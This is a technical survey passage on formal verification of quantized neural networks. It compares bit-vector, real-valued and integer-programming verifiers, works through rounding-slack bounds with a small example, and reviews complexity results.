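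### The largest networks in each family

In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues verified a convolutional MNIST classifier of 2,238 neurons at 6 bits, but could not verify it at 7. This appears to be the largest network that any bit-vector study has handled. Henzinger and colleagues later made the queries much faster, but on a smaller network. General-purpose software verifiers perform poorly on networks with more than one layer.

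Manino and colleagues report that real-valued verifiers have proved robustness for networks with more than one million neurons, but that going beyond a few million remains a challenge. The most recent comparison comes from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on 3,373 queries in the main track, with an average time limit of 141 seconds. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94%), and Vibecheck came second with 3,108.

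The table compares results on image classifiers. A query counts as settled if the tool proved robustness or found an attack. ε is measured in shades per pixel or colour channel.

| Method | Network | Precision | ε | Settled | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-vectors (Giacobbe and colleagues) | 890 neurons | 10 bits | 1 and 2 | at least 81% | median 9 h |
| Bit-vectors (Giacobbe and colleagues) | 2,238 neurons, convolutional | 6 bits | not stated | at least 99% | median 3 h 39 min |
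| Simplified bit-vectors (Henzinger and colleagues) | 890 neurons, possibly 858 | 6 bits | 4 | 56% | median 5 s over all ε |
| α,β-CROWN | CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | real | 2 | 93% | limit 1,000 s |
| α,β-CROWN | CNN-7, CIFAR-10 | real | 8 | 99% | limit 1,000 s |
| α,β-CROWN | 2.5 to 3.8 million weights, CIFAR-100 | real | not stated | 80% | limit 100 s |

CNN-7 is a convolutional network trained to be easy to verify. Its figures cover all 10,000 test images, presumably including misclassified ones, which need no proof.

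The competition results do not apply to integer networks. One benchmark uses binarized traffic-sign classifiers, but none of the published benchmark descriptions mentions multi-bit integer layers. The organizers check each reported violation by running the input through ONNX Runtime in floating point. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference computation can differ from the real arithmetic that many of the tools assume. The organizers accept a reported proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample.

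### Why neuron counts mislead

Neuron counts for image classifiers usually include the input pixels, which need no verification. If the counts of 2,238 and 890 both include the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the solver had to handle 1,454 neurons in the larger classifier and 106 in the smaller. That is about 14 times as many neurons, and the median time at 6 bits was 12 times as long. With one more bit, the smaller classifier took almost five times as long to verify, and the solver could not verify the larger one.

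For a real-valued verifier, difficulty depends mainly on how many ReLUs are undecided, meaning their input can be either positive or negative within the allowed region. The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million weights and 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 queries change only one pixel. Each first-layer filter covers 3 by 3 pixels, so changing one pixel affects only nine positions in that layer, and all other neurons in the layer stay constant. Similarly, α,β-CROWN solved 20 of 21 queries on image-generating networks with up to 68 million weights, but these networks have only five inputs.

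Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more undecided ReLUs, and the competition uses the results as harder test cases.

A larger ε also does not always mean more timeouts. CNN-7 timed out on 6.6% of images at ε = 2 but on only 1.3% at ε = 8. These are two different networks, each trained for its own ε. Training for the larger ε made the second network more robust but less accurate. It classifies 57% of images correctly, compared with 84% for the first. A version with wider layers timed out on 14.3% of images at ε = 2 and 1.3% at ε = 8.

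The choice of queries also affects the share solved. For CIFAR-100, the developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the benchmark, removed images that a simple bound computation could prove robust, so 80% understates how often their tool would succeed on unfiltered images. α,β-CROWN also ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues had about one processor core for each query.

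Much of the gap has opened since 2020, as real-valued methods improved. In 2020, Giacobbe and colleagues noted that studies of real-valued tools often used networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons. When they ran Reluplex on the real-valued version of their convolutional network, it failed with numerical errors. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the original verification times in 2017 ranged from seconds to days, and some queries never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 queries with a limit of 116 seconds per query.

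### Relaxing and splitting a ReLU

Real-valued tools owe much of this progress to a simple approximation. Suppose the input x of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Its output y then satisfies three linear inequalities:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the graph of ReLU. For x between −4.125 and 7.875, the third inequality is y ≤ 0.656(x + 4.125). At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value from 0 to 2.71.

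α,β-CROWN carries linear bounds of this kind through the network to obtain bounds on the outputs. This takes mostly matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly. The tool also adjusts the slopes of the bounds to make the result tighter.

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which picks an undecided ReLU and considers the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. In each case ReLU is a straight line, so the approximation error at that neuron disappears. Once every undecided ReLU has been split, linear programming can settle the query exactly. Splitting n undecided ReLUs gives 2ⁿ possible combinations of cases, but good bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

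An integer neuron has such a linear piece only where the clamp makes its output constant. Between 0 and the cap, the output is a step function, with up to 255 jumps for an unsigned 8-bit value. Splitting at zero removes the bend there but not the jumps.

### Linear bounds with a rounding slack

A real-valued tool can still give sound bounds for an integer network if it allows for the rounding. Let x be the accumulator, including the bias, and let k be the number of places in the shift. As in int-blasting, x = 2^k × q + r, with a remainder r from 0 to 2^k − 1. The shifted value is q = x / 2^k − r / 2^k, and the last term is at least 0 and less than 1. Therefore:

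x / 2^k − 1 < floor(x / 2^k) ≤ x / 2^k

The slack, or difference between the exact and rounded values, is at most 1 − 1/2^k, which is 15/16 for a shift of four places. If the device rounds to nearest, the result is within 1/2 of the exact quotient.

The clamp does not make the slack larger, because it never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart. Suppose a tool has linear bounds L and U for the clamped but unrounded value. The integer output y then satisfies

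L(x) − 1 < y ≤ U(x)

The tool only has to lower each neuron's lower bound by one unit and start from the stored integer weights, because that one unit covers the rounding of neuron values but not of weights. The accumulator must also be wide enough not to overflow.

Debbas and colleagues obtain tighter bounds by treating the rounding and the clamp as one function. They enclose its graph between two parallel lines and prove that no closer pair of parallel lines encloses it. For the range from −4.125 to 7.875, with rounding to nearest, their formulas give a strip 3.18 units high, compared with 2.71 for plain ReLU, so most of the imprecision at this neuron comes from approximating the bend at zero. If a neuron is certain to stay between 0 and the cap, ReLU causes no error and the whole strip comes from rounding.

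Some tools can already represent the rounding step. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, includes bounds for the floor function, so a user could express an integer layer in it directly.

### How the slack grows from layer to layer

Each layer passes on the slack of the previous one and adds its own. Let E be the largest slack of any neuron in one layer. For each neuron of the next layer, add up the magnitudes of its weights and divide by 2^k, and let A be the largest of these totals. The slack in the next layer is then less than

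A × E + 1

For example, a neuron with 64 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 10 and a shift of six places has a total of 640 / 64 = 10. With A = 10, the slack is less than 1 after the first layer, 11 after the second and 111 after the third. An 8-bit neuron has only 256 possible values, so the last bound is almost useless. If A is below 1, the slack never exceeds 1 / (1 − A) at any depth.

The actual error is usually much smaller than a sound bound, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel, while the bound must cover the case where they all have the same sign. A tool can account for some of the cancellation by combining the weights of several layers before taking absolute values.

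The example network of Zhang and colleagues, whose first layer appeared above under interval analysis, shows how the bounds work in practice. With rounding to nearest, its hidden neurons and its second output neuron compute:

y₁ = round((9x₁ − 20x₂) / 16)

y₂ = round((24x₁ + 17x₂) / 16)

z = round((13y₁ + 7y₂) / 16)

Suppose x₁ lies between 9 and 11 and x₂ between 1 and 3. No clamp applies in this region. Without rounding, z equals (285x₁ − 141x₂) / 256, which ranges from 8.37 to 11.70. Rounding changes each hidden neuron by at most 1/2, and together these errors change z by at most (13 + 7) / 16 × 1/2 = 0.625. Rounding z itself adds up to another 1/2, so the total slack is 1.125 in each direction.

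The output therefore lies between 7.24 and 12.82, and because it must be a whole number, it is between 8 and 12. Running the network on all nine inputs confirms that both 8 and 12 occur, so these bounds are exact. Plain intervals would give 7 to 13. A tool that ignored rounding would report that z never exceeds 11.70, but the input (11, 1) gives 12.

### Why an exact answer needs integer search

The bounds are not always exact, and splitting ReLUs cannot always make them so. Suppose that x₁ in the same network can only be 9 or 10. Then z never exceeds 10, but the tool cannot prove it. Without rounding, z is at most 10.58, and the slack raises this bound to 11.71, so the tool cannot exclude an output of 11. No clamp applies, so the tool has no ReLU to split.

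To prove the claim, the tool has to use the fact that the inputs and hidden values are whole numbers. The only pair of whole hidden values that could still lead to an output of 11 is y₁ = 4 and y₂ = 17. The input (10, 1.5) would produce this pair, but 1.5 is not a possible stored value. The tool can therefore consider two cases:

- If x₂ is at most 1, then y₂ is at most 16.
- If x₂ is at least 2, then y₁ is at most 3.

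Neither case allows the pair, so the claim holds.

Solvers for integer linear programs split on a variable when the real-valued solution gives it a fractional value. A ReLU needs at most one split, whereas an 8-bit neuron may need many to fix its exact value. Good bounds reduce the number of splits, but the worst case is much larger than the 2ⁿ cases for n ReLUs.

### Integer programming between the two

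Verifiers based on integer programming combine exact rounding with linear reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that their tool, QVIP, was about 100 times faster than the bit-vector tool of Henzinger and colleagues and solved more queries within the same time limit. They tested QVIP on networks with 858 to 894 neurons, 4 to 10 bits per weight, and 8-bit inputs. Some queries allowed changes of up to 30 shades, while Henzinger and colleagues had tested changes only up to 4.

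QVIP is also fast enough to find the largest ε at which a network is still robust for a given image, using binary search, instead of only testing one fixed ε. This takes several queries per image, but averaging the results over many images gives a single number for comparing networks with different precisions.

Both tools model the rounding exactly, so the speed-up suggests that bit-blasting, which hides the linear structure of the sums, causes part of the gap to real-valued tools.

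However, integer programming does not close the gap in scale with real-valued verifiers. QVIP's test networks were all smaller than Giacobbe and colleagues' convolutional network. Debbas and colleagues count integer programming, including Huang and colleagues' 2024 method, among the exact methods that struggle to scale.

### Whether the problem is harder in theory

Henzinger and colleagues proposed a more fundamental explanation for the gap. They proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the output condition can be any formula in a simple bit-vector logic. By comparison, verifying real-valued networks with linear conditions is NP-complete.

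A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate checkable in polynomial time. Here the question is whether a counterexample exists. PSPACE contains all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in NP is also in PSPACE, and most researchers believe that some problems in PSPACE are not in NP. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

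The proof translates formulas with "for all" and "there exists" into networks. Consider the statement that for all truth values a and c there exists a value b that equals "a and c". The two variables after "for all" have four combinations, so the network uses four-bit words with one bit for each combination:

| Variable | Word |
|---|---|
| a | 0101 |
| c | 0011 |
| b | 0001 |

The network generates the words for a and c and takes the word for b from its input. The output condition checks the formula at all four positions at once. Here the word 0001 passes, so the statement is true.

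The order of the quantifiers matters too. In "for all a there exists b such that for all c", b may depend on a but not on c. The network enforces this by repeating the first two bits of b, which leaves only 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111. None of them passes, so the second statement is false.

With m variables after "for all", the construction needs words of 2^m bits, so 20 such variables need words of 1,048,576 bits. The problem description stays short because it gives only the width of the words, as a 21-digit binary number. An 8-bit word has room for three such variables, and a 32-bit word has room for five. The construction therefore supports no conclusion about networks with 8-bit neurons and 32-bit accumulators.

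For a fixed width, the problem is in NP. A counterexample for an MNIST classifier consists of 784 pixels of 8 bits each, or 6,272 bits. Checking it requires running the network once, which takes at most 52,544 multiplications for the 784-64-32-10 classifier, and testing the output.

### What later complexity results settled

Alsmann and colleagues worked out how the complexity depends on the arithmetic and on the type of condition:

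| Network and arithmetic | Linear conditions | Bit-vector conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rational numbers | NP-complete | not covered |
| Network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Rational network, fixed-point format given in binary | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational network, floating-point format with a fixed exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Rational network, any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

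In the last three rows, the network has exact weights and the problem description specifies the number format, whose width can be exponentially larger than the description's length. In the second row, the weights are stored at full width, so the description is at least as long as a weight.

NP-hardness holds even for very coarse weights. The proof uses a network that evaluates a propositional formula with only a few simple weight and bias values, such as 1/2 and 1.

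For the PSPACE results, Alsmann and colleagues had to show that polynomial memory is enough. Their method reads very wide fixed-point numbers one bit at a time, starting from the right. It stores only the current position, the carries and some information about rounding and active neurons, never a whole number. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to align it with the other, and this shift can be very large. This is why the method requires a fixed exponent width, and why the last entry in the table is still open.

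The two groups explain the PSPACE result differently. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantized network, because deciding the bit-vector condition on its own is only NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the condition, because the problem stays in NP when the conditions are linear. According to the table, the extra difficulty arises only with both bit-vector conditions and a width given in binary. Checking robustness requires neither, and for a ten-class classifier it takes at most nine queries with linear conditions, one for each wrong class.

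Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound verification of quantized networks is possible with no asymptotic overhead over real-valued tools. Their conclusion concerns the complexity class, which ignores polynomial factors that can be very large. For the 784-64-32-10 classifier, a real-valued tool may have to split on the activations of 106 neurons, while the estimated circuit at 8 bits has about 27 million gates.
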